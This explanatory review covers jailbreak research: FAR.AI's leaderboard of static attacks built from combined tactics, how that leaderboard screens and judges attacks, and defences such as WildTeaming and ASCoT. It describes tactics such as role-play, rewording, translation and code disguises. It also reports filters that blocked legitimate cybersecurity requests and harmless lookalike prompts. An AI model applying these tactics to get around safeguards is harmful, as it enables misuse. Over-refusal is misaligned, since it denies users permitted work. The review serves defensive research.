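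Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him explaining that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause is separate from Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes as a precaution and not a response to a particular risk.

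The pause doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that Fable 5.2's filters are robust, because the standard for robustness rises with the model's abilities. Filters that take an expert 30 hours to defeat with a universal jailbreak may be enough for a model that adds little to what a library offers, but not for one that could guide a novice through most of a dangerous project.

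## FAR.AI's leaderboard: counting tactics that work across a domain

Bounties and expert tests show how long skilled people take to find one universal jailbreak, but not how common such attacks are. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how common they are by running the same 1,500 prebuilt attacks against several companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of the four newest models and none on the other two.

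The attacks don't adapt to the target's replies, and only the goal changes between uses. The test therefore measures how well a tactic works across a domain without refinement.

### From 67 tactics to 1,500 attacks

Timm and colleagues collected 67 basic tactics, which they call primitives, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. They adapted most of them instead of copying the prompts, because developers patch well-known prompts while the underlying idea often still works. The primitives have four roles:

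- 23 core strategies present the goal and can serve as an attack by themselves.
- 21 augmentations add supporting material to a core strategy.
- 17 transforms change the form of the content, for example by translating it.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages for use after the target's first reply.

In the bookshop, the core strategy might be to ask for reading-group notes. The attacker could also claim to have finished the novel, translate the message into Finnish and follow up with a standard request for more detail.

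There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the core strategies. One experienced red teamer put together another 500, also spread evenly, by choosing additions that tend to work in practice, and did not tailor these combinations to any model or domain.

### Goals and screening

The 360 goals are split into five domains of 72 each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals openly state a harmful purpose. The other half give no purpose but ask for technical information that has little legitimate use.

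As a control, the team sent every goal to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 never complied, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied at least once on one goal, and Grok 4.5 did so on 15. Repeated asking therefore explains very little of the results below.

Running every attack on every goal would take 540,000 attempts per model, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

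1. Try the attack on 8 goals, and continue if it succeeds on at least 4.
2. Try it on 24 different goals, and continue if it succeeds on at least half.
3. Try it on all 72 goals. The attack counts as universal if it succeeds on 75% of them.

The screening rejects few good attacks, since an attack with a 75% chance of success on each goal would pass the first stage 97% of the time. The 75% threshold is looser than Anthropic's standard for a universal jailbreak, which requires an answer to every question. However, Anthropic's participants could reword parts of an attack between questions.

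### Results in July 2026

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Target | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

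Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks.

The expert's attacks were universal 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone drawing from the random pool would need about 16 attempts on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and 56 for Gemini. With the expert's pool, one or two would usually be enough. Knowing which tactics have worked before greatly reduces the number of attempts needed, and a tactic library stores that knowledge.

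The models' settings don't explain the gap between them. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level in the first stage, while Grok and Gemini ran at their highest. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the settings favoured Grok and Gemini, the two models that failed.

A more serious gap is that the comparison includes no harmless requests, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score in that domain. Fable 5's filters blocked many legitimate cybersecurity requests by design, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the leaderboard doesn't measure what ordinary users lose.

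### What a universal jailbreak costs

The simplest cost estimate is the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The random search on Grok found 63 jailbreaks at $58 each, for a total of about $3,700. In the cyber domain alone, each jailbreak cost $24, according to FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

This average can mislead because many of the jailbreaks may be versions of the same idea. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds the two pools together and counts 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. But all 448 come from the same 67 primitives, so the number of separate weaknesses must be far smaller.

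Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated the cost for an attacker who tests candidates in random order and stops at the first universal one. In simplified notation, the formula is

cost = c · m · (V / W) · R

where c is the average price of a query, m is the average number of queries per candidate, V is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 goals, and tests it on up to 103 if it does well. A sample of 103 is large enough to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% fairly reliably.

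R corrects for near-duplicates. The overlap between two attacks is the number of primitives they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any that every attack uses. Two attacks with three primitives each, two of them shared, have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. The effective number of different attacks, if both are equally good, is

2² / (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.33

so R is 2/1.33, or 1.5, and the estimated cost rises by half.

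By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where random search found one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. Both methods put the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average and is the most expensive of the four here. The estimates therefore show a large gap between models, but they depend too much on the method to rank the domains within one model.

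Neither figure is the total cost of an attack. Both assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and pays only for queries.

### What zero successes show

If a fraction p of the random pool were universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, the chance of drawing none in 1,000 attempts would be

(1 − p)^1000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of the attacks in the pool are universal jailbreaks for this model. The same holds for GPT-5.6 Sol. This calculation is the rule of three, which also gave the limit on hourly discoveries in Anthropic's first bounty programme.

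With a limit of 0.3%, a pool of 100 million combinations could still contain up to 300,000 attacks. They would be hard to find by chance, taking more than 300 draws on average, but the test can't rule them out.

FAR.AI estimates that such a search would cost at least $14,200, a figure best read as a rough order of magnitude. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for every model and domain without a success, whether or not the attacker first screens candidates on eight goals. But their formula depends on the price of each model's replies and the number of queries per candidate, so the lower limit should vary with both.

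The rule of three doesn't apply to the 500 expert attacks because they are not a random sample, but they may still be the stronger evidence. If expertise multiplied the success rate on Fable 5 by 12, as it did on Grok, 500 failed expert attacks would be equivalent to about 6,000 failed random ones, and the limit would drop to around 0.05%. It is unknown whether expertise helps that much against a well-defended model.

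Neither calculation covers attacks built from other primitives, or narrow jailbreaks that work on only a few goals. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and trained a new classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time. The company restored access to Fable 5 with the new classifier on 1 July, about two weeks before FAR.AI tested the model.

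### How many successes the judge missed

The judge uses GPT-5.4-mini to score how fully the reply complies, how relevant it is to the goal, and how much of a list of harmful details it contains. A reply must pass a threshold on each score.

Timm and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 600 replies. The judge agreed with the labels 89.0% of the time, counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. These figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy a little, because the team rechecked only the 84 replies on which the judge and a human had disagreed. That review could only lower the error rates, and it changed 18 labels to match the judge.

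Missing almost a quarter of successes has a large effect when the threshold is 75%. By the formula for judge errors given earlier, an attack with a true success rate α would have a measured rate of

0.764α + 0.023(1 − α)

This reaches 0.75 only when α is about 0.98. If the judge made mistakes equally often on all replies, an attack would have to succeed on nearly every goal to count as universal. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, even a perfect attack would score 67% on average and fail.

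The judge can't be too strict to recognize good attacks, because the expert's pool produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3. It probably misses borderline answers more often than complete ones, and the counts for Grok and Gemini are still likely to be too low.

Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros. The 600 replies included 100 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model related to those in the final test. After the second review, the human labellers found no successful jailbreak among those 200.

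The judge doesn't check whether the answers are correct. Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which jailbreaks degraded the answers of more capable models less, but they didn't measure this themselves. Correctness matters for judging how severe a jailbreak is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale covers scope and ease of discovery, which are close to what FAR.AI measures. But its most important rating is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, which a count of universal jailbreaks can't measure.

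### Experts and chance find the same weak spots

Two models with universal jailbreaks and five domains make ten combinations. Timm and colleagues ranked these ten by the average success rate of the random attacks, then by that of the expert attacks, and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is 10 and d is the difference between a combination's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The result was 0.93. For comparison, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on would give 0.94, so the two rankings were nearly the same.

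Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding different ones. If so, the weak points depend mainly on the model and the domain, and a developer can locate them with a random search that takes little compute. But that search would badly understate how serious they are, because the expert's attacks succeeded much more often.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Both pools used the same primitives and gave the core strategies equal shares, so some of the agreement came from the design. Average success rates also don't show why attacks succeed, since random and expert attacks could do equally well in chemistry by exploiting different weaknesses. A stricter test would compare the two pools goal by goal, or use an expert who had never seen the 67 primitives.

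Biology offers more direct evidence that safeguards differ by domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak there on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the expert's attacks found none on Grok 4.5. When Timm and colleagues sent the goals without a jailbreak, both companies' systems blocked most biology requests before the model produced any text:

| System | Biology requests blocked | Requests blocked in the other four domains |
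|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97–100% | 0–3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81–83% | 0–39% |

A filter built for biology is the obvious explanation for both results, although the judge's high miss rate in that domain may have contributed. Defences other than early blocking can also work. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked at most 20% of the plain requests in chemistry, radiological and nuclear topics, and explosives, but still had no universal jailbreak in any of them.

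### Broad tactics and local ones

The random pool also shows what individual primitives contribute. Because the team added augmentations, transforms and follow-ups at random, the attacks with a given primitive should resemble those without it in every other way, on average. The difference between their success rates is the primitive's marginal lift:

lift = ASR with the primitive − ASR without it

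This assigns credit better than AutoDAN-Turbo's comparison of two prompts, but it averages over all combinations. A primitive that helps only when combined with one other primitive could therefore have a lift close to zero.

Some primitives raised the success rate in every domain on both Grok and Gemini. Others raised it for some combinations of model and domain but had little effect or lowered it in the rest. The five primitives the expert most favoured relative to random selection all had positive lift, while the five the expert left out had lift around or below zero. So the expert's experience from other tests carried over to this one.

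The same pattern appears in whole attacks. Most of the universal jailbreaks from the random pool worked in only one domain, while many of the expert's worked in three or more. A tester who keeps one overall ranking of tactics would find the broad ones but could discard a tactic that works best in a particular domain. This is a reason to keep separate records for each risk category, as JailbreakSkill does.

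### Static and adaptive attacks

All 1,500 attacks are static, meaning the attacker fixes them before contacting the target. Adaptive attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, search for a working prompt by testing the live target and changing the attack in response to its replies. An attack written by a language model is still static if the model never sees those replies. A conversation can also be static, as with FAR.AI's follow-ups, where the attacker sends the same message whatever the target has answered.

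Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because a search that takes many queries is practical for a handful of goals, but not for hundreds of goals and many attacks. They also say that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static ones stop making progress. The test therefore leaves out the strongest attacks in the cases where it reports zeros. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, accepts this limit in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* and presents the result as a minimum that any deployed model should reach.

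GPT-5.5 illustrates how much the omission can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, but expert red teamers at the UK's AISI had already found one for cyber requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-turn agentic tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, which could explain part of the difference.

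The same thing happened with GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, writes that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and added defences, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar attacks. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol shortly after the launch and found no universal jailbreaks.

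OpenAI had also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and planned to keep running automated red teaming after release. This suggests it didn't expect static tests to be enough.

The networking and security company Cisco tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and adaptive conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attacks' success rate on Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. On GPT-5.4, it rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%, and on Anthropic's models it rose from a few per cent to only 11% to 16%.

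The two tests ranked the models differently, so doing well against single prompts did not guarantee doing well against an attacker who adapts. But on Amazon's three Nova models, conversations succeeded less often than single prompts. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also stop after one message, and should do at least as well on the same goals. So the two tests probably used different material, and the gaps between their rates don't measure adaptation alone. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* recommends a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which would cover more than half of the models tested.

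### The minimal standard and later models

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily found combination of the listed tactics reliably produces dangerous help in the five domains. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already use, though one that passes may still be insecure.

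FAR.AI recommends layered defences, including filters on requests and replies, monitors on the model's reasoning or internal activations, and training the model to put developers' instructions above users'. It also advises developers to test combinations of tactics, because a model that resists each one separately can fail when an attacker combines several.

FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted version of its report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. This is responsible, but it makes the test harder to repeat. A model that later resists the same 1,500 attacks may have become more robust in general, or its developer may have patched only those attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard and add new models as companies release them.

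Comparing Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 shows why each release needs its own test. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert's attacks had found on Grok 4.3, but it had similar or larger numbers in the other four domains. It also scored lower on the security company F5's index, where higher is safer, with 45.20 compared to 70.28 for Grok 4.3. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* reports that Grok 4.5 has the lowest score of any model in the index and Claude Fable 5 has 98.01, which agrees with FAR.AI's results.

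Grok 4.7 has since scored 93.31 in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. If F5's scores are comparable from month to month, the July results no longer describe Grok's current safeguards. However, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

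## Adversarial Déjà Vu: training a defence on tactics instead of prompts

How much a developer can fix after a test like FAR.AI's depends partly on what the testers report. Suppose they send the bookshop five messages that got its assistant to reveal the endings of five crime novels. The bookshop can train the assistant to refuse those five messages, but someone who rewords one, or asks about a romance, may still succeed. If the testers report that the assistant reveals endings to anyone who claims to have finished the book, the bookshop can write hundreds of messages with that claim, about every kind of novel, and train the assistant to refuse them.

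The second kind of repair still depends on someone having described the tactic. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters less than it seems, because new jailbreaks mostly recombine elements of older ones. If so, a model trained on enough combinations of known tactics should also resist most future attacks. Two projects from 2024 had already moved partway from training on prompts to training on tactics.

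### Rapid Response: from one prompt to a thousand

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed in *Rapid Response* that a developer can't stop every new jailbreak, but can notice one after it has been used and update the filter before many people use the same jailbreak. Their best method has three steps.

1. Take one successful prompt for each kind of attack.
2. Have a language model summarise the tactic in that prompt and write up to 1,000 new prompts that apply it to other harmful goals. They call this proliferation.
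3. Retrain the filter on these prompts, together with harmless messages from real users.

They tried this on six kinds of attack, including PAIR. The retrained filter cut the success rate by 99.6% on new goals and by 93.6% on altered versions of the attacks, such as ones that used a different encoding. The first figure is probably too high, because all the goals came from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates.

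Peng and colleagues also trained a filter on the original prompts alone, repeating them until the training set was as large as the one from full proliferation. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against this filter, compared with 1.3% after full proliferation. This is close to a direct comparison of repair by prompt with repair by tactic, and repair by tactic let through about a ninth as many attacks. The prompts added by proliferation varied in both goal and wording, so the test doesn't show which kind of variety helped more.

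The filter refused only slightly more harmless messages than before. But those messages came from ordinary chats that had passed a screen for inappropriate content, so few of them would have looked like jailbreaks.

Later systems automated more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) detects inputs unlike those in its training data and learns from them. It needed a median of two updates to block every attack of a new kind. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at the security company Sangfor that adapts a filter to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

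*Rapid Poison* (2026) describes how an attacker who can get prompts into the fast update process can corrupt the filter's training data. Even a fast update comes too late if a single harmful answer can do serious damage, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

### WildTeaming: tactics from real users

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) started from tactics. The team collected 16,854 prompts from two public sets of chatbot conversations, most written by people who had not been asked to attack a model. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of the prompts, then used GPT-4 to search the rest for those tactics and new ones. Merging similar descriptions left 5,688 tactics.

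They used these to build WildJailbreak, a public training set of 262,000 prompts and replies. It covers four kinds of request: plain harmful requests, harmful requests rewritten with two to seven tactics, harmless requests on sensitive-sounding subjects, and harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. To see what each kind contributes, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different parts of the set.

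| Safety data added | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeed | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and jailbreak | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

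Training on plain requests left most of the weakness in place. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar problem with reasoning models, where safety training on plain malicious requests helped against several known attacks but helped less against WildJailbreak.

The first column of results makes the method look better than it is, because the team made the test attacks in the same way as the training attacks. "Do Anything Now" attacks, a family of role-play prompts that users shared online, are a better test, and 14% of them still worked.

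The model trained only on harmful requests refused nearly every WildJailbreak attack, but also more than half of the harmless lookalikes. Against the "Do Anything Now" attacks, it did much worse than the model trained on all four kinds of request. It had probably learned to refuse prompts written in a certain style, even harmless ones, and so missed harmful prompts written differently. The harmless lookalikes therefore seem to teach the model to judge the request instead of the tactic, as well as limiting unnecessary refusals.

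Training on tactics alone wasn't enough either. The model trained on jailbreaks and lookalikes still complied with 20.8% of plain HarmBench requests, compared with 3.1% for the model trained on all the data.

WildJailbreak has since become a standard resource. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, includes the WildJailbreak test set among its safety benchmarks.

### Building a dictionary of tactics

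WildTeaming drew its combinations from a list of thousands of tactics, many of which overlap. Dabas and colleagues asked whether a much shorter list could account for all of them, and for tactics published after they made the list. Wei and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that combining simple ideas gave the strongest jailbreaks. Dabas and colleagues added a four-step test of recombination on published jailbreaks.

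1. Collect attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024.
2. Compare each plain harmful request with its jailbreak version, and have a language model name and describe the tactics, or "skills", that turned one into the other. According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, this produced 16,901 skills.
3. Compress the skills from attacks published before 15 August 2024 into a dictionary of about 397 basic elements, or primitives, each with a readable name and definition.
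4. Try to reconstruct the skills in later attacks from those primitives.

The reconstruction has to be sparse, meaning that it uses only a few primitives at a time. Otherwise, a mixture of hundreds could imitate almost anything and would explain nothing. The standard way to achieve this is to turn each description into a list of numbers, x, and choose the weights wᵢ that minimise

‖x − Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

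where the dᵢ are the primitives. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its strength.

Take a dictionary of four primitives, A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0, 0, 1) and D = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and a new skill x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.9). With λ = 0.2, three possible reconstructions compare as follows:

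| Primitives | Weights | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B and D | 0.5, 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| D | 1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

B and D together give the lowest total. They reproduce x with a small error, but describe it more simply than A, B and C do. For a truly new skill, the error would stay large. For example, if x had a large fourth number and every primitive had a zero in that position, no choice of weights could reproduce x.

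### How strong is the evidence for recombination?

On average, Dabas and colleagues needed only five to seven primitives to reconstruct a skill from a later attack. They also scored how well the primitives explained the later skills. The score rose as they added more attacks to the dictionary, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, apparently on a five-point scale. They interpret this as a sign that new attacks are becoming less novel.

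The date split makes this a real prediction, because the later attacks were not used to build the dictionary. But the papers run only to November 2024, so the later attacks all come from the three and a half months after the cutoff. Researchers who publish within a few months of each other have read the same papers and often use the same models to write their prompts. The recombination may therefore reflect how people invent attacks more than which attacks are possible. A test on attacks from 2026 would be much more convincing.

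The dictionary is also very flexible, with more than five trillion ways to choose six of its 397 primitives, before setting any weights. Reconstructing descriptions of ordinary writing techniques with the same dictionary would be a good control. If those descriptions scored nearly as high, the score would mainly reflect how broad the primitives are.

The size of the dictionary also doesn't measure how many weaknesses models have. WildTeaming counted 5,688 tactics and Dabas and colleagues counted 397 primitives, but the first number depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as one, and the second depends on how much the algorithm compresses. Real users may know tactics that don't appear in research papers. The WildTeaming team found an average of 6.3 tactics per user prompt, compared with 4.6 per PAIR prompt.

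### Training on new combinations

The defence built on the dictionary is called Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT). It applies several primitives at once to a harmful request and trains the model on the result, so the training data contains many mixtures of tactics instead of copies of known attacks. The 397 primitives form about 79,000 pairs and 10 million sets of three. No training set can cover them all, so the method works only if the model generalises from the mixtures it was trained on to the rest.

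Dabas and colleagues used ASCoT to train two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B. It made both substantially more robust than other defences did to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over a conversation, and kept refusals of harmless requests low. The best ASCoT model resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini, a much more capable reasoning model, and refused harmless requests about as often.

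Adversarial Déjà Vu also found that covering more tactics mattered more than adding data. Training on deeper combinations of tactics helped against attacks that combine many of them, which fits FAR.AI's advice to test tactics in combination.

No independent replication of ASCoT seems to have appeared, but Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, tested the claim about coverage with a different system, unrelated to RedDarwin. They trained a filter over 20 rounds while an automated attacker expanded its list of tactics from 50 to 200. They set aside whole families of attack for the test, grouped by how the attacks work rather than by wording.

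| Filter | Unseen attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Early version, 50 tactics | 54% |
| Further training, same 50 tactics | 49% |
| Further training, growing list of tactics | 38% |
| Same, with the attacker adapting to the current filter | 26% |

Training on more tactics helped, while more training on the same tactics barely did, which supports Dabas and colleagues. About half of the advantage over the fixed list came from letting the attacker respond to the current filter and find which listed tactics the filter still missed.

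A quarter of the unseen attacks still got past the filter, even though nobody had adapted them to it. If new attacks recombine old tactics, 200 tactics were not enough to cover them.

How often the filter blocked harmless requests again depended on the harmless examples in its training. The final filter let through 80% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which are a hard test because each resembles a harmful one. That fell to 59% without disguised harmless prompts in the training, and to 25% without any harmless prompts.

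### Defences that need no tactics

Other 2026 results cast doubt on whether a defender needs a list of tactics. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that strengthens or weakens selected attention heads, which are small components inside the model. It rejected 96.58% of attacks when trained on plain harmful requests and two kinds of jailbreak, and 96.44% when trained on plain harmful requests alone, with hardly any change in its refusals of harmless requests. *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the internal state of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak.

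This seems to contradict WildTeaming, where more than half of the attacks still worked after training on plain requests. The attacks and models were different, but the method was too. WildTeaming trained a model to produce refusals, and the model had to learn when to refuse, whereas AttentionSwitch changes the model's internal processing directly. If a model already recognises most disguised requests as harmful, a defender may only need to connect that recognition to refusal, and examples of each disguise would add little.

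Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for such recognition in two open models. They measured two internal signals, one for whether the model registers a prompt as harmful and one for whether it is about to refuse. Three kinds of successful jailbreak changed these signals in three ways:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Role play ("Do Anything Now") | Active | Suppressed |
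| Rewording (PAIR) | Suppressed | Active |
| Requests disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Both signals returned once the model had already begun to comply, strongly for the role-play and PAIR prompts and more weakly for the code prompts. Chua and colleagues therefore trained each model so that the two signals rise together, both when it reads the prompt and when it writes the reply. This cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of almost five on each model.

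### Does a shared description mean a shared cause?

Reconstructing an attack's description from older descriptions shows that the attacks read alike, but not that they work for the same reason inside the model. Chua and colleagues' results suggest that jailbreaks can work in at least three ways, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) also found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while others change whether the model registers harm.

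Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested more directly whether jailbreaks have a common cause. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 methods and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models, and over 80% on three, when tested on the kinds of attack they had trained on. They often did worse than guessing on a kind of attack left out of training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different internal features.

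That conclusion is a little too strong, since a probe can miss a shared feature by relying on easier clues that differ between attacks. But if one internal cause explained most jailbreaks, the probes should have transferred better.

Angell et al. (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, found that role-play jailbreaks transfer between models far more often than jailbreaks written in cipher. They suggest that natural-language attacks exploit ways of representing meaning that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of a particular model. A dictionary of tactic descriptions includes both kinds but doesn't show a defender which are likely to work on the next model.

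One way to test the dictionary would be to train a model against a single primitive and then try many attacks. If the primitive corresponds to a real weakness, attacks that depend on it should fail more often, and the rest should work as before.

### Weaknesses tied to one goal

Training a model against a tactic generally protects it even when the tactic is used for goals that were not in the training data. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests a method that trains a model to process a disguised request as it would the plain one. On held-out goals in fixed jailbreak templates, the attack success rate fell from 62.6% to zero for the open model Qwen3-8B and from 73.5% to 11.2% for Gemma 4 E4B, where some combinations of goal and template still worked.

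Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, show why such leftovers are hard to predict. They took 75 small models that other researchers had trained from scratch, using 25 datasets and three random seeds for each dataset. They gave every model the same safety training, which included WildJailbreak data, twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They then tested 1,212 combinations of 91 jailbreak templates and 300 harmful requests.

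When two models differed only in the order of their safety training, the same template was best for both in 67% of pairs. When their original training runs differed too, the share fell to 27%, even with the same data.

Chang and colleagues then subtracted the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request. This left the effect of each particular pairing, such as a template that works unusually well for one request. Two copies of the same original model agreed on these effects far more than two models trained separately on the same data. The difference between the two correlations was 0.525, compared with 0.210 before the subtraction. The effects are therefore lasting features of a model, not random noise, and giving two models the same safety data does not make them the same.

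The models have about a billion parameters, and the study counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. It also found that the prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as well on another trained separately on the same data, so most of what a defender needs to fix is probably shared between models. A description of the tactic is little help with the rest, because the template may be weak in general and the request usually easy to refuse. Only the successful prompt records the problem in these cases, so a developer who receives both kinds of finding should keep the prompts.

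Some harmful requests get past a filter without any tactic, and in Sangfor's system Ming and colleagues repair these failures differently from those caused by a new form of attack. For a new form, such as a request rewritten in classical Chinese, a model works out the rules of the rewriting and applies them to harmless requests and to requests from ten categories of harm. When the harm itself is new, the system keeps the phrasing ordinary, varies the examples within that one category, and pairs them with harmless requests on the same topic so that the filter doesn't learn to block the topic. One such gap was requests for help with gambling, which a bank might find in its traffic after the filter had let them through. They were plainly worded, so training the filter on more disguises would not have helped it catch them.
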